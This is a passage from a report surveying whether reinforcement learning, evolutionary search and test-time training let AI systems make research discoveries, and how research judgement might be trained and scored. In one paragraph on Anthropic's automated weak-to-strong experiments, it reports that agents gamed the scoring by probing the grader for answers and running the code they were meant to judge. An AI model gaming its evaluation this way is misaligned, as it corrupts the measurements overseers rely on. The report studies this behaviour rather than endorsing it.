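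For a company that wants discoveries, the loss of variety is the more worrying result. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes three possible effects of training: preserving rare correct solutions, making common ones reliable, and finding new ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning only makes common solutions reliable, and it can destroy rare ones. A model trained heavily this way on standard maths and code may therefore be a worse starting point for discovery than its scores suggest.

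The order of training may be part of the problem. Developers usually train a model to imitate worked answers before they start reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) skips that stage and applies reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this improved both pass@1 and pass@32.

### What the base model has to supply

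The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable old one is less sharp than this dispute suggests. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each right 40% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 10,000 attempts, so a test with 256 attempts will almost always count the task as unsolved. If training raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the model completes the task about 11% of the time. It can now do something it practically never did before, without having learned any new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the apparent new abilities of trained models this way.

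Training seems to add new abilities most clearly on long tasks. Yue and colleagues had suggested that it might add more if models could act, see the result and act again. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tests models on such tasks, including a game of crossing a frozen lake and coding over several rounds. The trained models, including Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. This is probably the most encouraging evidence that training can create new abilities useful for research, because research is much closer to these tasks than to a contest problem. However, the models were small, and a program could check every outcome.

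In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of their models' training data to find out when reinforcement learning extends the range of problems a model can solve. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. On problems within the original range, this training improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The gains disappeared when the training problems were far too hard.

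Zhang and colleagues think this reconciles the two camps. Studies that found no new abilities had mostly tested familiar maths and code, where pretraining leaves little for later training to add, while the more optimistic studies had used unfamiliar tasks just within the models' reach. By early 2026, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) described roughly this view as the current consensus, though it still called the debate unresolved.

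Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of a model's pretraining data covered a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When the setting made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning could not carry the model's skills over to it. At 1% it could, even for problems with 20 operations. So pretraining may need to supply only a little of an ability for later training to build on. It is hard to say whether ordinary text supplies even that much for research judgement, because published papers seldom describe abandoned approaches.

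In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) goes further and argues that asking whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities makes no sense until one specifies what the base model can do. Qu's experiment uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applied in turn, they change 48213 to 82134 and then to 12134. Qu taught three models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, to do each operation almost perfectly on its own. With 64 attempts per problem, none of them solved any of the 150 problems that combined the two.

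After reinforcement learning on combined problems, both Qwen models still scored zero. The third model, Gemma, went from solving none on the first attempt to solving 48%. Qu found in the records that before training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those 6 only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts.

That rate is lower than the one in 10,000 that looked hopeless above. The model learns nothing about a problem from a group of attempts that all fail, but it can still get better at that problem if what it learns from successes elsewhere carries over. A model that has worked out how to chain two operations on one string can do the same with any other string. In mathematics, a new trick in one proof often helps with others. It is much less clear that whatever made one research project succeed would help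 with the next. If it wouldn't, the model would need a separate lucky attempt for each discovery.

### Curricula and partial credit

Developers can give a model worked examples instead of waiting for it to succeed by chance. After Qu showed Qwen3-1.7B 100 worked examples of combined problems, it solved 6% of the test problems on the first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. The same 100 examples did not help models that had never learned the second operation on its own. With 300 examples, these models also began to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning then raised their scores to between 17% and 40%.

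Cai and colleagues turned this into a curriculum for real maths problems:

1. Give the model 256 attempts at each problem and record how many it needs before it first succeeds.
2. Pick 20 problems near the limit of its range, half of which it solves only after many attempts and half of which it can't quite solve, and train it to imitate a teacher model's solutions.
3. Apply reinforcement learning to problems hard enough to be useful but easy enough to produce some successes.
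4. Measure the new limit and start again, for three rounds in all.

Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had left unsolved. They also failed 38 problems that the base models had solved, which left 350 unsolved. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning did better than the curriculum on two of the three tests.

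The curriculum is harder to apply to discovery because no teacher knows the solution to an open problem. Some of the gain probably came from what the teacher knew, since Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model extends a model's range. A model could instead start with easier problems and progress to harder ones. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this can work, since practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations helped with problems that had 15 to 20. But they could make a problem slightly harder by adding one operation, and nobody can control the difficulty of research questions that precisely.

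Partial credit is another way to address this difficulty. In the ten-step task, if only the finished result is rewarded, fewer than 1% of groups of 64 attempts give the model something to learn from. If a verifier can also reward the first step, which succeeds in 40% of attempts, nearly every group contains both successes and failures at that step. The model can then improve the first step before it has ever completed the task, and move on to the second. Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding correct intermediate steps also made models less likely to earn the reward through faulty reasoning. They had a list of every correct step because they had generated their problems with a program.

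A research project has no such list. A developer could give credit for running a fair comparison or reporting a failed test honestly, and either practice would have improved the agents' rejected papers. Giving credit for picking a promising hypothesis is harder, because someone has to judge whether it was worth testing before the results are in.

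## What have AI systems discovered where results can be checked?

Partial credit is much easier to give when a computer can measure how good a result is. A fast program can score higher than a slow one, and a tight bound on a mathematical constant can score higher than a loose one. On problems like these, AI systems have made discoveries that hold up when experts check them, and some cost only a few hundred dollars each. The methods used to make them search for one excellent result, while ordinary reinforcement learning is meant to improve the typical result.

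### The average attempt and the best attempt

Suppose a model could follow either of two policies, meaning ways of choosing what to try. Policy A always scores 0.8. Policy B has a 1% chance of scoring 1.0 on each try and otherwise scores 0.5. B's average is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1.0, or 0.505, so ordinary training would favor A. But in 200 tries, B has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, of scoring 1.0 at least once. Its expected best score is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.87, or about 0.93. A's best is still 0.8, so it could never beat a known result of 0.9. B has the higher expected best score whenever the model gets at least 92 tries.

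In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) define a discovery on such problems as a result that scores higher than the best one known. They point out that ordinary training gives no special reward for passing this threshold. If the fastest known program takes 2,000 microseconds, one that takes 1,900 might require a breakthrough but would earn nearly the same reward.

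Their objective replaces the average score with

log(average of exp(βR)) / β,

where *R* is the score of an attempt and β sets how much extra weight high scores get. (The division by β isn't in their formula, but it puts the result on the same scale as the scores.) When β is close to zero, this is just the average, and as β grows it approaches the best possible score. For policy B it comes to 0.51 when β is 2 and 0.85 when β is 30, so at the higher setting training would prefer B to A.

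Suppose that out of 64 attempts, one scores 1.0, ten score 0.8 and the other 53 score 0.5. Training on the average score reinforces the best attempt and the ten good ones, but the ten together get more than five times as much reinforcement as the best. Under the new objective, each attempt's weight is its exp(βR) divided by the group's average, and training reinforces only attempts with weights above 1. With β at 30, the best attempt has a weight of about 62 and the ten good ones about 0.15 each, so training steers the model away from answers that are good but not exceptional.

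No single value of β worked well for every task. A high value made training unstable at the start, while a low one hardly distinguished between attempts later on, when the remaining improvements were small. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore had the method adjust β during training.

Favouring the best attempt also favours attempts that the scorer overrates. If a faulty scorer gives full marks to one worthless attempt in a thousand, the average score hardly changes. But 5,000 attempts will almost certainly include at least one such attempt, and it may well rank first.

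### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, looks for the best attempt without changing the model's parameters at all. It works as follows:

1. The user describes the problem, supplies a simple starting program, and writes an evaluator, which is a program that scores any candidate.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better-scoring programs found so far and shows them to a language model.
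3. The model rewrites them to produce new candidates.
4. The evaluator runs each candidate and scores it.
5. The higher-scoring candidates join the collection, and the loop returns to step 2.

For hard mathematical problems, the candidates are usually programs that search for an answer. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the advantage. Asking a language model for a new program is slow and expensive, but the program can then cheaply examine millions of possible answers within a time limit such as 100 seconds. Each program starts from the best answer found so far and is scored on how much it improves that answer. The loop tends to favour programs that search broadly at first and ones that make fine adjustments later.

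Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes tests on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, improving on Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Within Google, it found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power, and it sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini by 23%, which shortened training by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, a job that had previously taken people months. The reports of these internal gains come from Google, which now sells access to the system.

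Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Each problem usually took no more than a few hours to set up. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for one problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved that the construction works, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check. Two other constructions inspired new papers by Tao, but people still had to recognise which constructions deserved a paper.

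The system depends on a score that improves gradually, and Georgiev and colleagues say that it sometimes struggles without one. Designing such a score can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards guided it towards valid solutions. An expert can write a first evaluator in an afternoon and still need months to work out what it should reward.

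AlphaEvolve also provides some evidence about model size. It benefits from larger models and needs only thousands of samples, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used small models, needed millions of samples and did not benefit from larger ones. On one fairly easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost 15 to 30 times less per token. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost much less overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that mixed the two models sometimes did better than runs with the strong one alone, perhaps because the weaker model suggested different approaches.

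Other groups have rebuilt AlphaEvolve's method. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open version, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the approach doesn't seem to depend on anything unique to Google.

### Training the model on the problem itself

In AlphaEvolve, the prompts improve but the model doesn't learn from its failures. Yuksekgonul and colleagues keep the collection of earlier solutions and also train the model on the one problem it is trying to solve. They used gpt-oss-120b, a model from OpenAI whose parameters anyone can download. A run goes like this:

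1. Choose eight earlier solutions to build on. The choice favours solutions that have led to a high score, with a bonus for ones that the method has rarely tried.
2. Have the model make 64 attempts to improve each one, or 512 in all.
3. Run and score every attempt, and add the results to the collection.
4. Update the model's parameters once, using the objective that favours the best attempts.
5. Repeat for 50 rounds and keep the best of the 25,600 attempts.

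A run costs about $500. The table compares its results with the previous best human results, the best from other AI systems, and those from the same model making 25,600 separate attempts without training.

| Problem | Best human | Best other AI | Same model, no training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
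| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul program on an H100 chip (microseconds) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA program on an MI300X chip (microseconds) | 1,654 | none | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| AtCoder fishing-net contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

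The method set records on five of these seven problems. It also matched the best known ways of packing circles into a square. TriMul and MLA are calculations inside AI models. The organisers of the TriMul contest reviewed the winning program and found that its strategy was similar to that of the best human entry but better executed.

Some of the records are very narrow. The fishing-net program won by 65 points out of 567,000, and it started from another AI system's program that would have come fifth. The Erdős problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal groups so that the most common difference between a number in one group and a number in the other comes up as rarely as possible. The constant in this problem was already known to lie between 0.379005 and 0.380924, and the new result removes about 2.5% of that range. Training doesn't account for all of this improvement, because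 the untrained model had already beaten AlphaEvolve's record by making enough attempts.

The TriMul problem provides the best evidence about the objective, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues reran it with parts of the method removed. All the runs used the same model and number of attempts.

| Training | Best time when building on earlier solutions | Best time when starting afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Objective favouring the best attempts | 1,203 | 5,274 |
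| Objective raising the average | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| None | 2,061 | 5,352 |

Training on the average hardly helped, even when the model could build on earlier solutions. The new objective made the program much faster, but only when the model could build on earlier solutions. When every attempt started afresh, all three versions produced programs that took about four times as long to run as the best human program. This is one problem, with one reported result for each version, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

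They also ran the mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. It beat the first version of AlphaEvolve, which used larger Gemini models, on both autocorrelation inequalities. But it set no records, and gpt-oss-120b did better on all three problems in analysis and number theory. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b come from different companies and differ in more than size, so these results only suggest that a better base model and a better objective both help, as the combined claim predicts.

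The cost may fall much further. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) reaches the same circle-packing result with Qwen3-8B in 384 attempts instead of 25,600, using a method that keeps the attempts varied. The method's best result is also better on three of the four problems tested.

None of this makes the model a better researcher in general, because it is trained only to solve the problem at hand and doesn't have to do well on others. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the method works only when scores vary continuously. They say the most important direction for future work is problems with rare or all-or-nothing rewards and problems that a program can't check.

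### AI research with a score

Results in AI research can also be scored. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, in which AI agents closed 97% of the gap and two people closed 23%. The nine agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, worked in parallel for five days, shared their findings on a forum, and could submit results for scoring as often as they liked. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The models the agents experimented on had only half a billion and 4 billion parameters, so each training run took less than two hours.

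The 23% is a weak benchmark for human researchers. The two people were among the study's authors, and they spent seven days tuning four published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also ran for 800 hours in total. A fairer comparison would use a human team with the same freedom and number of scored attempts.

The agents' success also depended on people supplying variety. When each agent started with a different research direction, however vague, the group progressed faster and ended with a higher score. Without this help, the agents soon converged on a few ideas. Wen and colleagues question whether agents need research taste at all, or only enough diversity, if only the final result counts. It is plausible that diversity is enough when an experiment takes two hours and a program scores it, because testing a bad idea takes an agent little more effort than rejecting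 it. This is less plausible for the shadow evaluations, where a bad direction took up most of a six-day project and no score showed that it was bad.

Some of the discoveries did not carry over to new settings. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on judging mathematics and code. The best one worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. They also tested one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, where it raised the score by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they didn't adapt the method well enough, but they also found that the agents tended to exploit quirks of particular models and data.

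Some agents exploited the scoring. They changed a prediction, checked whether the score went up, and worked out the correct answer from that. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and blocking them led the agents to find new ones.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger study with stricter controls. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deceiving users and flattering them. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents never saw the test questions, and a second model read their code before it ran. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between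 the original model's score and a perfect one. On all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test the agents didn't know about.

Opus 4.8 also wrote the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues' graders rejected. In that study it had to decide for itself what counted as progress, and it was unproductive. It did better here, where it could test about 150 methods against a score. The scaffold and the size of the task were also different, so the score may not be the only reason.

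For comparison, 28 researchers, averaging two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of many noisy measurements. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, which suggests that even experienced researchers need to experiment.

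Starting the agents from human ideas made no difference to the final score, whereas assigning them directions had made a difference in the earlier experiment. The agents in the later study all began by reading a survey of published methods, which may already have given them the variety that people supplied before. Their methods still followed the literature closely, and on flattery 98% were versions of one published approach. Two extra runs accepted only ideas that another model judged novel. Their methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks, but in a separate behavioural test one run's did much better and the other's did worse.

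Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in the safety score, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%. The result is useful, but Sonnet 5 was given a fixed list of ten faults to correct, and someone first had to notice each fault and work out how to measure it.

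### Mathematics in 2026

A mathematical proof either works or doesn't, so there is often no score that an AI can improve gradually. AI has still produced its most impressive discoveries in mathematics, including the three problems from famous lists that, according to METR, it helped to settle in 2026.

- The Jacobian conjecture is on Stephen Smale's list of problems for the 21st century. It says that a certain simple test on a set of polynomials guarantees that one can always reverse them. Alpöge, working with Claude Fable, found a counterexample in three or more dimensions.
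- Problem 44 on Ben Green's list of 100 open problems is about how much survives when one repeatedly removes numbers by a fixed rule. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro showed that the answer is no.
- One half of Green's Problem 100 asks whether finite permutations can approximate every group, a group being the algebraic structure that describes symmetry. OpenAI's Astra constructed one that they can't approximate.

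The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is the easiest to verify, because a computer can test its explicit formulas. The result about groups depends on a longer argument, which experts have to read or translate into a form that a program can check. At the time of METR's note, Green had not marked either of his problems as solved.

Three problems are too few to establish a trend, and METR calls the evidence weak. Between 2019 and 2025, people solved just under two of Green's problems a year. Solutions credited to AI surged in 2026 on the much longer list of problems left by Paul Erdős. But METR dates those solutions by the year of the paper cited, a method the list's keeper advises against, and it also finds an increase in 2024 that it can't explain. New preprints in combinatorics roughly doubled from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, though these counts don't measure how many of the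 preprints matter.

It is even harder to say what kind of training produced these results. The three solutions came from general-purpose models, and outsiders don't know how much mathematics those models practised on or whether they were rewarded for new results. More is known about AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a language model generated easier versions of each problem, and AlphaProof then trained on them by reinforcement learning. This procedure doesn't need the known solutions to Olympiad problems, so it could also work on an open problem.

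If the general models received only the usual reward for correct answers, their results would count against the idea that discovery needs its own reward. They would support the LessWrong argument that practice on hard problems is enough, at least where people have already written down the questions, as they had in all three cases. Even when an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, he was giving it one of the most famous questions in mathematics. METR warns that such a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

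### Does training explain which fields sped up?

METR compared discoveries across fields, counting them whether or not AI got the credit. The sharpest increase was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit.

| Software | Reported in all of 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 | 24 June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August |
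| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August |

The share of flaws credited to AI varies widely. METR could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws, but only 1.3% of the Microsoft reports mention AI. The totals also tend to overstate the importance of the new flaws. In one database, reports rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, but the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10%. However, attacks often come months after a flaw becomes public.

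METR found no clear increase in progress on optimising algorithms. AI systems have contributed five records to a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, but these account for only a small share of the progress. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the usual rating scale since 2013, with no sign of a change. Every record in theoretical work on multiplying very large matrices still comes from a human proof, although AlphaEvolve improved the method for small ones.

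If training effort explained these differences, progress should be fastest where companies train their models hardest. Vulnerabilities and mathematics fit well enough, since models practise a great deal on code and proofs. Optimisation doesn't fit, because it also involves writing code, yet progress there has been slower. The models also seem to have the skill, since Claude Mythos Preview made Anthropic's test code 52 times faster. Companies may give their models little practice in improving code that is already very fast, but nobody outside the companies knows how they divide training between fields.

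METR offers other explanations for the differences, including spending. Anthropic has pledged up to $100 million of credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues spent about $500 per problem. Spending may explain much of the rise in vulnerabilities found, but it doesn't explain the results of the language-model contest. Jerry Tworek, an AI researcher, says people have already used a lot of computing on that contest, with "not much coming out of it yet".

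Secrecy is another possible explanation, since a company that finds a cheaper way to train its models has good reason not to share it, and some laboratories restrict what their public models will do in AI development. That could hide progress in training methods, but it can't explain the case of Stockfish, which is open-source and unrelated to training language models.

METR is also unsure about the quality of its data, which agents collected and people checked as best they could. Some of its optimisation records were unlikely to show an effect of AI in 2026. One comes from a commercial program whose latest release in the data is from 2025, and another from a compression contest that forbids graphics processors. Also, every vulnerability adds one to the count, however minor, while a speed record changes only when someone beats the previous best. A model that produces many decent results and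 few exceptional ones would therefore raise the vulnerability count much more than it would improve speed records.

The remaining explanation is that some problems are harder for AI than others. This explanation is most convincing for optimisation contests, because people have already found most of the easy improvements. Anthropic's test starts with code that a skilled person could make four times faster within a working day, whereas the language-model contest starts with code that experts have been competing to speed up for years.

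### Apples within reach

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty have turned this idea into a model of AI research, described in *Does AI speed up research?* by futureecon and Iyer. The model compares possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree, and an AI agent with a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people missed, but can't reach any higher. As of March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of skilled human work. Running the agent a second time wouldn't give another week's worth, because it has already found the improvements within its reach.

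Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements and agents can make the easiest 30. If nobody has tried to speed up the program, agents might make all 30. If people have already made 28 of them, agents will make the other two and then stop. A better model that can make the easiest 40 would add ten more in either case. Progress would therefore depend much more on how often better models arrive than on how many copies people run.

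The two programming contests in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' study fit this pattern. In TriMul, the second-best human program on the H100 chip took 73% longer to run than the best one, which suggests that the entrants had left a lot of room for improvement, and the AI's program beat them all. In MLA, the top four human programs were within 7% of each other, and the AI's program failed to beat the best. Two contests can't prove much, but the spread of human results may be an easy way to predict where agents will do well.

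The model also explains how reports of vulnerabilities could surge while optimisation shows no increase, even if agents are good at optimisation. There is a huge amount of software that no security expert has examined closely, and programmers write more every day. Mathematics seems to fall in between, with a few famous problems that generations of experts have worked on and a great many minor ones that hardly anyone has tried.

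futureecon and Iyer conclude that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas. The apple-picking model doesn't show this. It assumes that there is a limit to what agents can reach, but it doesn't say whether the limit comes from taste, size, training or the software around the model. The TriMul experiment suggests that it isn't fixed by the model alone. The same model, making the same number of attempts, went from 5,352 microseconds to 1,203 once it could build on its earlier solutions and learn from the best of them.

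The model also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. An agent that speeds up a known algorithm has a goal and a way to measure progress, because someone else has already decided the algorithm is worth improving. Burda and Edwards had no existing record to beat when they decided to study grokking.

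## Can judgement about research be trained?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and no program can score the choice of a research question as directly as it can time code. A developer who wants to train research taste therefore needs a measure that tends to be higher for better research. Researchers have tried expert preferences, citations, similarity to later papers, experimental results and written checklists, but all of these also reward things nobody wants.

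### What the stand-ins reward by mistake

The most direct approach is to ask experts which ideas they prefer. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 26 language models propose hypotheses about the questions behind recent papers, then asked the scientists who wrote each paper to rate them. The 6,749 who replied, from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. They gave a hypothesis's chance of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty. A model trained to get high ratings from them would propose safe extensions of what they already believed.

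Citations are free to collect, but they favour fashionable topics and famous authors, and they can take years to arrive. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by comparing only papers from the same field and year. Even so, a judge trained on citations can rely on arguments that would be just as good if the method didn't work. In one example, the trained judge correctly predicted that a paper on an optimisation algorithm would get more citations than one on producing training data, partly because such algorithms stay in use longer.

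Developers can also reward a proposal for resembling papers published after it. This favours ideas that other people were about to have. An idea ten years ahead of its time gets no reward, and neither does a correct warning that a line of research will fail, because researchers seldom publish failures. Bao and colleagues found that all 26 models proposed null hypotheses (claims that two things are unrelated) less often than scientists did, and they suspect the cause is the shortage of published null results. A reward based on published papers would make models propose them even less often.

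Experimental results are the most objective signal, since an idea that raises a benchmark score has passed a real test, but that test covers only what the benchmark measures. Grokking would have done badly in any comparison of benchmark scores, because Burda and Edwards's odd result didn't beat an existing record.

With a rubric, an expert or a model lists what a good answer should contain, and a second model checks the answer against the list. This can reward an answer that mentions the right points without developing them. The score can also depend heavily on how strict the checker is. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) gave language models problems taken from 1,214 conference papers and had one of those models, GPT-OSS-120B, rate how closely the solutions matched the researchers' own. GPT-OSS-120B was also the strongest solver. By its own ratings, it rediscovered the human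 method in 75 to 84% of cases when a rating of 4 out of 5 was enough, and in 15 to 20% when a 5 was required.

### Researchers often disagree

Expert preferences make a poor reward if experts don't agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton measured expert agreement while building a benchmark of judgement about AI safety research at Anthropic. They started from 93 proposals by human researchers and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have motivated them. The same model then wrote 135 new proposals to answer 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

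Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time. This doesn't mean that they were guessing. If each researcher independently picks the better proposal with probability *q*, two of them agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

An agreement rate of 53% corresponds to a *q* of about 62%, so a perfect judge would match any one researcher's choices only about 62% of the time, and nobody could tell from those choices that it was perfect. This estimate of *q* is too high, because researchers who follow the same mistaken fashion will agree more often without being right.

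Discussion raised agreement only for preferences in which a researcher still felt strongly confident afterwards. Agreement on those rose to 68%. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and they limited how often any one proposal could appear. On the remaining 92 pairs, other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

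The recorded discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23% the researchers made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Experiments could settle many of the disagreements about predictions. Disagreements about priorities are harder to settle, and a reward model trained on them would have to favour some researchers' priorities over others'.

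### How well do models judge now?

On the 92 pairs in TASTE, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and the other models scored lower, down to about 41%. The margin of error with so few pairs is about 10 points, so only Fable 5 did better than guessing, and only narrowly. It scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% at maximum effort. No other model improved so consistently with more reasoning. The models tested did not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

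Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated confidence by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured proposals that answered the original question most directly, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

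TastyBench, an earlier test that Baig and colleagues cite, used citations in place of expert opinion. It ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. Models compared the papers' ideas two at a time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at recovering the ranking. The papers were on one narrow subject and all had at least 20 citations, which makes the task harder than telling an influential paper from an obscure one.

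Automated judges also did badly outside AI. Bao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research to rate the same hypotheses that scientists had rated. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality, and the judges gave nearly everything marks somewhat above the middle of the scale. A developer who had used these ratings as a reward would have been training mostly on noise. The models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

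### Training a judge

Bao and colleagues then trained a judge of their own, starting from Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. The judge gives each hypothesis a score *s* and takes the chance that a scientist prefers hypothesis A to hypothesis B to be

1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

Training raises this chance for whichever hypothesis the scientist rated higher, and pushes the two scores further apart when the ratings were far apart. On new pairs in biology and social science, the trained judge agreed with the scientists 62 to 69% of the time, depending on the field and the quality being judged. The best general-purpose reward model agreed with them 49 to 55% of the time.

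Reviewers at 46 conferences agreed with each other 61% of the time about which of two papers was better. This is a loose comparison, because they were judging finished papers rather than hypotheses. The trained judge may have learned the scientists' prejudices as well as their taste.

Experimental results are a firmer basis for training a judge. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and recorded which method in each pair won on most benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 later ones, with a search tool that could read only older papers. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 77%. Training the model to write out its own reasoning first gave no improvement, so it seems to have learned to predict winners without learning to explain why they win.

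On 45 harder pairs about language, the system got 29 right. A majority vote of five experts got 22, and the best expert on each topic got a combined 27. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair and had no practice with feedback, while the model had learned from thousands of labelled examples. Still, their result suggests that forecasting experiments is hard for people too, and that a judge could be useful without being very good.

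The same training raised GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues think GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better and knows more recent research. If they are right, the training needs a good enough base model to work well.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result from a much smaller model. They trained Qwen3-8B on more than 10,000 pairs of ideas, using results from public leaderboards for language tasks. The trained model picked the winner in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. The advantage disappeared on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech and molecular chemistry, where different versions of the trained model scored between 29% and 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. The main test used the same leaderboards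 and years as the training data, so the small model may have learned which kinds of method win on them.

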